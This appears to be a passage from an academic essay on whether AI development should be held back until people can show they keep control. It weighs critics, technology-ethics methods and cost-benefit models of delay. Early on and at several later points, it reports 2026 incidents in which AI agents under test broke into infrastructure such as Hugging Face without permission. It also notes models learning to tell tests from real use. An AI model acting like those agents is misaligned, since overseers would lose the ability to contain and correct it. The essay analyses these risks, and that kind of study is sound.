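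The break-ins all happened during testing, and the September incident happened during training, so a limit that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent any of them. A check before release did keep GPT-6.1 Astra from reaching customers. But the internal model behind most of the July attack was never meant for customers, so no rule about release would have covered it.

The evidence from 2026 strongly supports the premise about badly specified purposes and partly supports the premise about resources. On the premise about capability, it shows that agents can get past barriers that competent engineers thought adequate, at least when the operators have reduced the safeguards. It does not show that any system could survive a determined attempt to shut it down.

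### Which premises the critics reject

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that developers can state a system's purpose badly, but deny that a capable system would therefore gain power over people. They argue that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well with minor ones, and that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail long before then. They also think control depends on much more than giving the machine the right purpose, since companies can monitor it, audit it, restrict what it can access and install automatic cut-offs, as they do with other hazardous equipment.

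The July incident gives them considerable support. OpenAI had not applied its customer safeguards to the tests. When it later ran the models with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its current monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Both results come from the company's own tests after the incident, when it knew what to look for, but they suggest that fairly ordinary precautions would have helped a great deal.

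The same incident counts against the idea that organisations give AI power step by step. The agents gained access to Hugging Face without anyone granting it, while OpenAI was still finding out what they could do. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that careless companies are a normal problem, which inspections and liability already deal with in other industries. That seems right, but those industries improved by learning from their accidents, so the reply works only if every AI accident leaves people able to learn from it.

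Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), a group associated with the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, take a harsher view. They think the literature on AI and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, is largely speculative. In September 2024 they searched two large databases for peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found 233, of which 81 remained after they removed duplicates and papers that dealt with it only in passing. Many of the writers assume that machines will become conscious, treat success at games and benchmarks as evidence of general ability, or put exact numbers on events that nobody knows how to predict. Almost none discuss the chips, data centres, money and politics on which any future AI will depend.

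They mainly target the premise about capability, and the philosopher David Thorstad, whose work they praise, attacks a strong version of it. Some writers expect AI to improve itself faster and faster until it far surpasses people. Thorstad argues that ideas get harder to find and that hardware eventually meets physical limits, so growth of that kind is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. He has a good case against anyone who relies on a sudden explosion of intelligence, but the loss-of-control argument does not rely on one. It does not require consciousness either, since the July agents did what they did whether or not they were conscious.

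Bareis and colleagues make a stronger point when they complain that the literature ignores material conditions. A system that escaped its operators would still need a great deal of computing power, which would have to come from a data center that somebody owns. Any estimate of the risk of permanent escape should allow for this obstacle. They also point out that AI companies gain attention from talk of uncontrollable machines. That is a reason for some suspicion of OpenAI's description of the July incident as a "warning shot", though the outside investigators and Hugging Face's own disclosure make it hard to dismiss the incident as publicity. The review's evidence is also rather old, since the search ended almost two years before the break-ins. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that relying on two databases leaves out work published elsewhere.

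Petar Radanliev, a computer scientist at Oxford, objects to how the argument describes the problem. In *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026), he compares AI with Talos, the bronze guardian of Greek myth, and the Golem, a clay protector in Jewish folklore. For each, he asks what authority people delegated, how they could override the guardian, and where it failed. He concludes that AI brings no new category of moral threat. In his view, harm comes from people who design badly, follow bad incentives or hand over responsibility, and machine autonomy explains it poorly.

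Much of what went wrong in July fits this description. People set impossible tasks, left safeguards off and failed to act on a warning from May. But Radanliev is mostly concerned with who is to blame, which can be clear even when nobody can stop the machine. He lists a means of override among the common features of artificial guardians, and he wants governance to preserve people's ability to intervene. The loss-of-control argument is about whether people would keep that ability if a system could work to undermine it. If they lost it, knowing who was responsible would be little help.

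### What experts think the odds are

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February, before these incidents. The report judged that AI systems at the time could not yet cause a loss of control, but that they were improving at relevant skills such as working on their own. It also reported that models were getting better at telling tests from real use, which makes good test results less reassuring. According to the report, experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

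Surveys show the same spread. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%. A different group was asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, and their median estimate was 10%. The second estimate should have been lower because the question leaves out every other cause, so the higher figure suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate. The survey also predates the agents involved in the 2026 incidents, and researchers who are good at building AI may not be good at forecasting what it will do.

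Individual papers differ even more. Among those that Bareis and colleagues reviewed, one argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, while another suggests that building AI agents on language models could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Insurers use records of past fires and car crashes to price those risks, but nobody can collect such records for an event that could happen only once. The estimates are a sign that many people who know the technology take the possibility seriously, but they are too unstable to serve as the probability in a calculation of whether to wait.

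## Why do standard methods of technology ethics not say when to stop?

Much work on the ethics of new technology follows one of four approaches: value sensitive design, technological mediation, responsible innovation or a list of principles. A company that used any of them would probably build better AI than one that used none. But all four are mainly ways of shaping a technology, whereas a precedence constraint holds it back until someone meets a condition.

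Suppose a company wants to train a model with ten times the computing power it used for its last one. Its engineers expect the new model to work unattended for weeks and to speed up drug discovery, but they cannot show beforehand that they could stop it if it worked against them. The company would use the model internally for several months before selling it.

### The empirical turn

Between the 1920s and the 1970s, the leading philosophers of technology wrote about technology as a whole. Martin Heidegger thought of it as a way of seeing the world, in which everything is a resource to exploit and control. Herbert Marcuse argued that advertising and mass media manipulate people's needs until they define their values in material terms. Jacques Ellul thought that technical progress reinforces itself and that societies too easily discard ethics when it gets in the way.

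In *Reimagining Technology in Technomoral Change*, Donovan van der Haak recounts how critics from the 1970s on objected that these writers overlooked morally important differences between devices, were too pessimistic, and were too sure that technology determines the course of society. Philosophers began to study particular technologies instead, such as bicycles, contraceptives and smart dolls, a change they call the empirical turn.

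Studying particular technologies closely made philosophy much more useful to engineers. Someone who thinks that a dam and a pacemaker express the same attitude to nature has little to tell a team choosing between two pacemakers. Close study also revealed effects that nobody could have deduced from the essence of technology. For example, prenatal scans give parents new decisions to make about a pregnancy.

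In exchange, philosophers mostly stopped asking whether a society should take a technological path at all. They also came to depend on having an existing technology to study. Powerful AI does not exist yet, so nobody can observe how people live with it, and anyone who fears losing control of it does not want to wait until it is built.

Van der Haak wants to bring back the older view alongside the newer one, because he thinks it explains how technology in general changes people's morals. But the older view would not provide a precedence constraint. Heidegger's complaint applies to a translation program as much as to a superintelligence, so nobody could use it to decide what to bar. Ellul's account is, if anything, a reason to expect any limit to fail. A precedence constraint needs a judgement about one class of machines. The empirical turn does not rule out such a judgement, and the difficulty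 comes from the methods people developed afterwards.

### Value sensitive design

Value sensitive design is a method for identifying the values of those affected by a technology and building them into its design. *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice* calls it probably the most prominent approach in engineering ethics of the last 30 years. Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, define a value broadly, as something that people consider important in life. They describe three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat as they learn more:

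- **Conceptual:** designers work out whom the technology affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. They include people who never use the technology, such as patients whose records a hospital's software holds.
- **Empirical:** they use interviews, surveys and experiments to find out what those people want and how they behave.
- **Technical:** they examine how existing features help or hinder the values, and then design better ones.

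An early project dealt with cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. The researchers began with informed consent, which they broke down into disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then checked versions of the two main web browsers from a five-year period against these criteria. In 1999, as in 1995, both browsers accepted every cookie unless the user changed the settings. The researchers built a version of the Mozilla browser with a sidebar that listed each cookie as a site set it. During testing they added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people who are constantly asked for consent may start to answer without thinking.

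The same steps would help with the proposed model. In the conceptual investigation, the company would find that the model affects everyone alive. Friedman and colleagues anticipate such cases and advise giving priority to people strongly affected and to large groups somewhat affected. In the empirical investigation, patients would probably ask for speed and others for caution. In the technical investigation, engineers could study the break-ins of July 2026 and then build better isolation, clearer records and a well-guarded off switch.

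All this would make the model safer, but nobody would have decided whether to train it. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat value conflicts, in most cases, as "constraints on the design space" rather than as either/or choices. That is good advice for office cameras, where a blurred picture can show colleagues who is in without revealing much else. AI allows compromises too, such as a smaller training run or more tests first, but after each one someone still has to decide whether the results are good enough to go on.

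Friedman and colleagues quote the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who complained in 1972 that where a simple man might ask "Do we need these things?", technologists ask what electronics will make them safe. The practical advice from Friedman and colleagues has no step for asking whether a technology is needed. Designers may start from a value, a technology or a setting, and the rest of the advice is about designing something.

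The method rules out a design only if another available design serves people's values better. It gives no reason to rank keeping control above finding drugs, and it binds only the teams that adopt it. It never puts the project on hold, so it needs no release condition.

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits (2010), in *What Values in Design?*, attributes the problem to the lack of an explicit ethical theory for trade-offs. She also warns that designers may mistake what people value for what they ought to value. If 70% of those interviewed wanted the company to train the model, that would be useful to know, but it would not show that training was right. She argues that designers need an ethical starting point they can state and justify in order to evaluate a technology.

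One of the conceptual questions Friedman and colleagues raise is whether moral values should outweigh or even trump other values, but they leave each project to answer it. This is sensible because designers disagree about moral theory, and a method tied to one theory would be of little use to those who reject it.

Others have tried to add the missing ethical theory. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* describes Aimee van Wynsberghe's version of the method for hospital robots, which takes attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness from the ethics of care. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* proposes a version based on what people are able to do and be. The method can even rank one value absolutely above another. In one office system that Friedman and colleagues describe, a person's wish for privacy overrides coworkers'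 wish to know what that person is doing. Philosophers call such a ranking lexical priority, because the first consideration must be satisfied before the second counts at all. A designer could give control over AI the same priority, but would need the added theory to justify it.

Few researchers who apply value sensitive design to AI add an explicit ethical theory. Cociancig and Heuer (2026), in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 37 studies and found only two that took their values from one. Only one study reported repeating any of the investigations, although repetition is supposed to be central to the method, and only one mentioned generative AI. One team complained of having no "ethical yardstick" for deciding which values should come first. The studies cover systems ranging from chatbots to missiles. A designer can use the method to improve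 a missile's controls and leave others to decide whether to build it.

These counts probably make the field look worse than it is. Cociancig and Heuer left out every study that altered the method, which would exclude most of the repaired versions, and their search ended in January 2025. They also report a rule that bars a use and specifies what would make it acceptable. Robbins and Henschke would allow opaque algorithms only where people can do without an explanation or where a human oversees the decision. For the proposed model, the result would depend on whether people could oversee a system that works alone for weeks, which is the point in dispute.

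### Technological mediation

Technological mediation is the theory that technologies shape how people perceive, act and judge, so that morality and technology form each other. In *Technology design as experimental ethics*, the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek (2013) uses it to argue that ethicists should accompany a technology by joining the people who design and use it, rather than act as "border guards" who stand outside it and decide whether to let it in. The technologies people live with already shape their moral judgements, he argues, so ethicists have no outside position from which to judge. Being against technology makes as little sense to him as being against gravity or language.

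Verbeek asks designers to anticipate how a device may influence people, assess those influences, and then design better ones into it. Influences can be physical, like a speed bump, or work through information, like a fuel gauge that makes people drive more gently. They also differ in strength and visibility. A building with several floors and no lift has a strong but hidden influence, because people have to take the stairs. To assess these influences, designers look at what they intend, what they might cause unintentionally, the form of the influence and the eventual results.

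Verbeek's main example is a system for people with a chronic lung disease. Sensors track patients' activity and condition, and a website tells them how much to exercise. An ethicist acting as a border guard would check that the system is safe, reliable and not too intrusive. Verbeek also asks what constant monitoring does to patients' view of themselves, and who takes the blame when a patient who manages the treatment gets worse. Designers might respond by letting patients check their condition only twice a day, or by requiring regular visits to a nurse. A yes-or-no assessment could easily have missed these improvements.

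If Verbeek's ethicist joined the company in our example, the most useful finding might be about the company's dependence on the model. Once the model summarised all the research, staff would see their own work mainly through its summaries. If it also replaced the laboratory staff, technological momentum would make the model hard to withdraw. The ethicist could recommend that staff keep reading original records and practise working without the model. Engineers who think of control only as an off switch could easily overlook this dependence.

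The argument against outside judgement is less convincing. People cannot step outside language, but they can still tell that a particular sentence is false. In the same way, people shaped by telephones and hospital scans can judge a machine that has not shaped anyone because it does not exist yet. Verbeek could reply that today's AI already influences what they think of the next system, and that living with powerful AI might change their moral standards. That would be a reason to treat early judgements as fallible, but people often have to act on such judgements.

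Verbeek says that people can still reject a technology, but none of his three tasks includes a point at which they would. Designers who follow him may refuse particular features after discussing the arguments for and against, and their decisions bind whoever invited the ethicist in. He also wants people to give up the idea that they can control technology and instead govern their relations with it. He means that no one can fully direct how technology changes society, which is plausible. But the engineers in the example need control in a much narrower sense, the ability to stop one machine, and his method does not make the project depend on that ability.

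*The Possibility of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Luo and Li, 2026) applies Verbeek's theory to AI and has the same gap. It describes three stages of AI. In the first, today's narrow systems carry out rules that people wrote. In the second, more general systems share moral decisions with people. In the third, superintelligence, Luo and Li expect that human ethical rules may no longer apply when people and machines disagree, and that machines would lead a new moral order. They give little evidence for this last stage, and their closest thing to an early example is the software that adjusts traffic lights in Hangzhou.

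If Luo and Li are right about superintelligence, people should decide before it exists whether they want that order. Luo and Li instead recommend value sensitive design, audits, education and shared governance throughout the life of the technology. They also want AI systems to let people intervene and make corrections, but they treat this as one desirable feature among several. A regulator could make it a requirement by forbidding anyone to train a more capable system until they had shown that people could still correct it.

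### Responsible innovation

Responsible innovation deals with the project as well as the product. *Developing a framework of responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten) divides it into four dimensions: anticipation, inclusion, responsiveness and reflexivity. Reflexivity means that innovators examine their own assumptions and motives. *A Framework for Responsible Innovation* (Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues) adds that people must be able to reflect on both the purposes and the products of innovation. Responsible innovation therefore has room for Weizenbaum's question about whether we need these things.

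The company would start by describing how the model might work against its operators. It would then have to question convenient beliefs, such as the belief that a rival will train the same model anyway, and consult people who are neither customers nor investors. If the outside experts split evenly on whether the engineers could stop the model, the company would have to act on this to be responsive. It could run another month of tests, train a smaller model or cancel the project. All three count as responses, and the framework does not determine which of them the evidence requires.

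Under the four-part test, responsible innovation allows people to bar a project at any stage and for many reasons, but it does not set a fixed point at which those reasons become strong enough. It also does not bind anyone until a funder, employer or government adopts it.

### The SPICE balloon

A British research funder did adopt it once, and the result is the best counterexample to the claim that these methods cannot stop anything. The project, Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE), studied whether particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. The team planned an outdoor test that involved pumping water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre high. According to The Conversation's *Geoengineering trial cancelled*, the aim was to collect data on how the balloon and hose moved in the wind. The researchers wanted the data for computer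 models of a much larger balloon, 20 kilometres up.

The funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, made the test depend on a stage gate, a review that a project must pass before it enters its next stage. Fondazione Bassetti (2013) explains that the gate was based on the four dimensions of responsible innovation and that an independent panel evaluated the project. The team had to meet five criteria: it had to identify and manage the risks, comply with the relevant regulations, and explain the project clearly to the public. It also had to describe possible future uses and their effects, and find ways to learn what the public and other interested groups thought of them.

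In 2011 the panel was satisfied about safety and legality but wanted more work on the other three criteria, so the funder postponed the test. Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring* noted that the tests were expected to be environmentally benign. The review therefore delayed an experiment that was probably harmless in itself, because of what it might lead to.

This was a precedence constraint, and all four questions have answers. The funder barred the outdoor test but let laboratory work and computer modelling continue. The funder could put the public's concerns first because people gave up only some engineering data in the meantime. The grant bound the team to the limit, and the team could lift it by satisfying the panel.

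The four dimensions alone would not have produced this result. Someone had to turn them into criteria that a team could pass or fail, and appoint judges from outside the team. The review had to take place before the test, and the funder had to be able to refuse permission. The company in our example pays for its own training run, so no funder can refuse it permission. A government could require similar permission by law, but it would then have to decide how much evidence of control is enough, which is much harder than deciding whether a team has properly consulted the public about a balloon.

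The team, not the panel, cancelled the test in May 2012. Matt Watson, the project's lead scientist, called the reasons complex in a statement, *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (Science Media Centre, 2012). The Engineer's *Cancellation for field study in climate-change project* lists governance, intellectual property and public engagement. A patent application for the delivery technology predated the project proposal, but the team learned the details only about a year after the project began. One applicant, according to Scientific American's *Canceled*, was Peter Davidson, a consultant who had advised the workshop that led to SPICE.

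*A charter for geoengineering* reports that, by Watson's account, the possible conflict of interest over the patent was a decisive factor in the trial's cancellation. Scientific American also reports his view that a field trial was "somewhat premature" without agreed rules for such experiments, although he found it hard to imagine a more benign one. Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* confirms that the laboratory experiments and simulations went ahead.

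The stage gate probably still mattered. Without it, the team might have flown the balloon in October 2011, at about the time it was learning of the patent. The delay gave the researchers time to deal with this problem, which the panel's criteria did not mention. It also meant the results would arrive too late to help much with the modelling, which made the test easier to give up. So SPICE is good evidence that a review can hold back research, but weaker evidence that the review's reasoning would have stopped the test for good. It is also not an independent trial of responsible innovation, because Stilgoe and colleagues worked alongside the project and developed their framework partly from it.

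### Lists of principles

Principlism is ethics based on a short list of general principles. It comes from medicine, as do four of Floridi's five principles. He and Josh Cowls added the fifth, explicability, in 2019, after comparing several prominent sets of AI principles and finding that they largely matched the medical four.

The principle of doing good favours training the proposed model, because new drugs would save lives, while the principle of avoiding harm favours waiting. Justice depends on who would get the drugs and who would bear the risk. Explicability counts against a model that nobody understands well, but that includes most current models. Autonomy is the most relevant principle. Floridi and Cowls think people should decide which decisions to hand over to machines, and should be able to take them back. A model that nobody could stop would clearly violate this principle, but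 they do not rank autonomy above the other four.

Some invented scores show why the ranking matters:

| Option | Benefit | Assurance of control |
|---|---:|---:|
| Train now | 10 | 4 |
| Wait for better safeguards | 3 | 9 |

Without a ranking or weights, the scores don't determine which option to choose, since each is better in one respect. If both columns count equally, training now wins by 14 to 12. If control counts double, waiting wins by 21 to 18. But if the benefit of training rises from 10 to 14, training wins again, by 22 to 21. Whatever fixed weight people give to control, a large enough benefit from training can outweigh waiting's advantage in control. People who want a precedence constraint need a different kind of rule, for example that no benefit counts until control scores at least 8. Waiting then wins however large the benefit of training becomes. Neither the rule nor the figure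 of 8 follows from the list of principles.

Writers on medical ethics expect doctors to balance the principles in each case. They have good reason to avoid an absolute ranking, because no surgeon could operate if avoiding harm always came first. Supporters of a precedence constraint can accept this for most decisions and still make an exception for permanent loss of control, but they have to defend the exception with an argument from outside the list of principles.

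Brent Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explains why balancing works better in medicine than in AI. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient and have legal duties to do so, whereas an AI company's main duty is to its shareholders. Medicine has also learned from terrible failures, with the Nuremberg Code of 1947 following Nazi experiments on prisoners and American research rules following the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers had no comparable history, few tested ways to turn principles into practice, and weak legal and professional accountability. At least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI by then, but he thinks their agreement hides deep disagreement about what words such as "fairness" and "dignity" require.

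Mittelstadt points out that there is no universally accepted hierarchy of principles for settling conflicts. This is as true of medicine as of AI. But medicine, unlike AI, has hospital ethics committees that can refuse a trial without such a ranking, much as the SPICE panel could withhold its approval. Governments have passed AI laws since 2019, so his point about legal accountability is now weaker. His point about ranking still holds, because legislators can pass a law without deciding which principle should come first.

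Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics clarifies who would make that decision. Hard ethics is the moral argument that people use to make or change the law. Soft ethics concerns what people should do beyond what the law requires, and it works best where the law is reasonably good. If the law allows the company to train its model, the company might still hold back for reasons of soft ethics, but its competitors could go ahead. A precedence constraint that binds everyone therefore belongs to hard ethics.

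When applied to the four-part test, the five principles raise many considerations but set no definite bar. They bind those who sign up to them but do not specify what evidence would be enough to go ahead.

### Should these methods say when to stop?

Value sensitive design and mediation theory start after someone has begun to develop a technology, so designers compare ways of building it and rarely consider not building it. People using a list of principles can consider that option, but the list includes no rule that one principle overrides the rest. People practising responsible innovation can raise the option and act on it, as the SPICE funder did, but only after someone has set the conditions and given a body the power to enforce them.

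Defenders of these methods can reasonably say that nobody designed them to issue bans. Legislators and regulators decide what people may build, and ethicists help people build it well. In *Values, Design and Information Technology*, Jeroen van den Hoven fairly describes value sensitive design as the "front loading" of ethics, because it brings moral values into research and development from the start. But this also means that a company can follow the method carefully without showing that it was right to begin.

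In *From Engineering Ethics to Ethical Engineering* (2025), Dazhou Wang, a philosopher at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, goes further in the same direction. He wants ethics to become part of engineers' tools instead of remaining an external constraint, with checks at every stage of a technology's life, from research to retirement. One of his examples is AI Fairness 360, IBM's free software for measuring how differently a model treats groups of people. Engineers can also use it to test ways of reducing the difference without losing much accuracy.

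Wang compares this change to the introduction of quality assurance in factories. But a factory inspector can reject a batch only because someone has already decided how large a defect is acceptable. Similarly, engineers can measure unfairness with IBM's software, but someone else has to decide how much unfairness should prevent a release. Loss of control does not even have an agreed measure, so better tools would not be enough without an external limit.

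Alexander Mussgnug (2025), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, looks for limits that already exist. He thinks ethicists who treat AI as new moral ground encourage developers to ignore norms that other professions have built over generations. Therapists, for example, keep what their patients tell them confidential, while companies have shared data from mental health apps for marketing. Mussgnug builds on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, in which breaking an established norm is a warning sign but not proof of wrongdoing. Nissenbaum accepts the new practice if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old norm did.

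This comes closer to a precedence constraint than most of what design methods offer. It puts a practice in doubt because established norms often reflect lessons from past failures. It also applies to everyone who works in the setting and gives a way to settle the doubt. It is still only a presumption, and Mussgnug describes his approach as moderately conservative. It would work well for an AI therapist, because therapy has norms that a regulator could enforce.

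It is harder to tell which profession's norms apply to the proposed model. It might do a chemist's work one day and a programmer's the next. It could also be dangerous during training, when it would not be doing anyone's job. The norms for hazardous experiments may fit it best, since there the question of whether to begin comes up before anyone has a product to improve.

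## Can costs, benefits and rights justify a prior limit?

If design methods and lists of principles cannot rank control above the benefits of AI, general moral theory is the obvious place to look. In *Ethics of AI*, Buijsman, Klenk and van den Hoven doubt that it will help much, because they think general theories are often not specific enough for new technologies. They find narrower theories, such as John Rawls's theory of justice, often more useful. They are probably right about how a bank should use software to assess borrowers. But whether to risk everyone's life for a very large benefit is in some ways a simpler question, and economists and philosophers have applied general theories to it directly.

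Consequentialists judge an act by its results, so they would hold AI back only if waiting did more good than harm. Other philosophers think people have rights or claims that good results for others cannot override.

### The break-even point

About 60 million people die each year and about 8 billion are alive. (Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the toll at 170,000 a day, or some 62 million a year.) Suppose that powerful AI would prevent all these deaths. A one-year delay would then cost 60 million lives. It would also save lives if a year of safety work made AI less likely to kill everyone. If the delay lowers that probability by r, it saves r × 8 billion lives on average, so waiting is better when:

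r × 8 billion > 60 million, or r > 0.0075

The break-even point is therefore a fall of 0.75 percentage points. A year that cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 4% would be worth the wait, but a year that cut it only to 4.5% would not. (The exact figure is slightly lower, because an AI that killed everyone would have saved nobody. At a risk of 10%, it is about 0.7.)

The figure depends heavily on how many deaths AI would prevent and on who counts:

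| Deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost in an extinction | Break-even fall in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---:|
| All | 8 billion | 0.75 |
| One third | 8 billion | 0.25 |
| One tenth | 8 billion | 0.075 |
| All | 80 billion, including future people | 0.075 |
| One tenth | 80 billion, including future people | 0.0075 |

It also matters whether AI would stop ageing. Most people who die in a given year are old. If AI cured their diseases but left ageing alone, they might gain ten years each, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average living person. If we count years instead of lives, the break-even point falls to about 0.19 points. It returns to its highest value, roughly 0.75, only if AI would give both old and young people centuries more to live.

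When future people count, this year's deaths make up a smaller part of the total. But the break-even point does not fall to zero, because during the delay humanity could go extinct from some other cause that AI would have helped to prevent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares that danger with the risk from AI itself. In the model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would reduce the risk from AI only as much as another year of waiting would add to the risk from other causes. If those other causes posed a risk of 0.1% a year and AI would remove it, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points. This comparison avoids the problem with Green's argument about infinite loss, because the same future is at stake whether people build AI or wait, so they can compare the two probabilities.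 Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

### Growth against extinction

AI companies promise wealth as well as longer lives. The Stanford economist Charles Jones studied how much risk that wealth would justify. In the first of two models in Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of use also brings a fixed chance of extinction. Society chooses how long to use it. Going on is worthwhile as long as

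growth rate ÷ yearly risk > value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption

In the United States, economists put the value of a year of life at around $250,000, and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the right-hand side is about 6. At a yearly risk of 1%, the left-hand side is 10 and society should go on, but at 2% it is 5 and society should stop at once. Jones says he made up both risks, and experts could not tell them apart.

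At an annual extinction risk of 1%, the time to stop depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare, which is a common assumption, society should use AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If welfare instead levels off towards a ceiling, society should stop much sooner. With a standard measure of risk aversion set at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

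In the second model, society takes the whole risk once, when it adopts AI. The alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year and a life expectancy of 100. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. Higher risk aversion means extra income loses value faster.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
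| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones thinks the lower two rows are more plausible. In those rows, even unlimited wealth would not justify a 10% risk, the median estimate in one of the survey questions about loss of control. This is a fairly strong argument for a prior limit if AI would mainly make people richer. If AI also lengthened life, the acceptable risk would be much higher, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra income does.

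People who want a limit should therefore ask which medical advances need powerful AI. If narrower systems could find most of the same drugs, waiting would cause many fewer deaths. Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for ageing, developed without superintelligence, could make a much longer delay worthwhile.

In Jones's model, giving future people more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI would lengthen lives. If AI would bring unlimited consumption but no longer lives, the acceptable risk at a risk aversion of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as future people come to count fully. But if AI would also halve the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because every later generation would live longer. In a simpler example, Jones shows that a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to double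 the human lifespan.

Few people would accept that bargain, which suggests that the calculation leaves something out. Jones identifies one possible omission. His model treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, whereas many people think the second is worse. He also leaves out the option of waiting for AI to become safer. Houlden (2024) adds that option in an extension of *The AI Dilemma* and, after correcting an error in his code in 2025, found cases in which a pause is the best choice.

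### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom, who did much to make AI risk an academic subject, directly addresses when to develop superintelligence. He counts only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

He first compares launching now with never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching then increases the expected length of life if

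(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. But a precedence constraint has a release condition, so its supporters are comparing a launch now with a launch later.

For that choice, Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year. The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ (1/40) before the launch and m₁ (1/1,400) after a successful one. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best course is to launch at once. For a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

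| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

A long wait isn't needed when safety work is very fast, and it gains people too little when the work is very slow. In the top row, the best course is therefore to launch at once and accept even odds of extinction. In the earlier example of option value, a delay in which nobody learns anything also gains too little. But it would be perverse to lift a limit on this basis, since developers would get permission to launch because their safety research was failing.

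The formula also overstates near-term deaths. At a constant death rate of 1/40, 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, die in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive are young or middle-aged, so their deaths come later. With a starting risk of 10%, a one-year delay has to cut the risk by about 2.2 percentage points to be worthwhile in Bostrom's model, but by only about 0.7 points at the current death rate. A more realistic model would therefore favour waiting in many cases where his does not.

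In Bostrom's analysis, the best delay also tends to be longer if people value distant years less or are cautious about gambles, since few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. The best delay is shorter if life after the launch would be much better, or if the worst off get priority, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

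In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal how risky the system is, the best plan has no fixed launch date, and developers launch if the results are good enough and keep working if they are not. This is close to a release condition, though he warns that it could be hard to write safety criteria precisely enough for a regulator to use.

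Bostrom's late pause puts the limit at deployment, and in his models, catastrophe can happen only at launch. If a finished system could escape during the pause, as the break-ins during OpenAI's tests suggest, some of the risk would come before launch, and the case for limiting development would be stronger.

He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful developers or to the military, computing power might build up and make later progress more sudden, and a temporary ban might become permanent. He says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, and he adds in a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that other important factors would affect the best date overall. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for speeding AI up, a position he finds abhorrent in present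 circumstances. They disagree in large part about whether it is reasonable to leave out future generations, even temporarily.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Cost-benefit analysis can become unworkable when it counts future people, because the numbers can get so large. Suppose that 10 million billion people could live in the future. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save 10 million lives on average. An official could use this to justify banning a new programming language, on the grounds that it might speed up AI a little. The language's inventor could answer that the ban might slow research on pandemics and so raise the risk by one in a billion. The result would depend entirely on which of them was right, and nobody could tell.

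Vast benefits cause the same problem. In Jones's second model, if the welfare from consumption has no ceiling, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers a ceiling. A ceiling on the value of lives is harder to defend, because the last million people saved would count for less than the first million.

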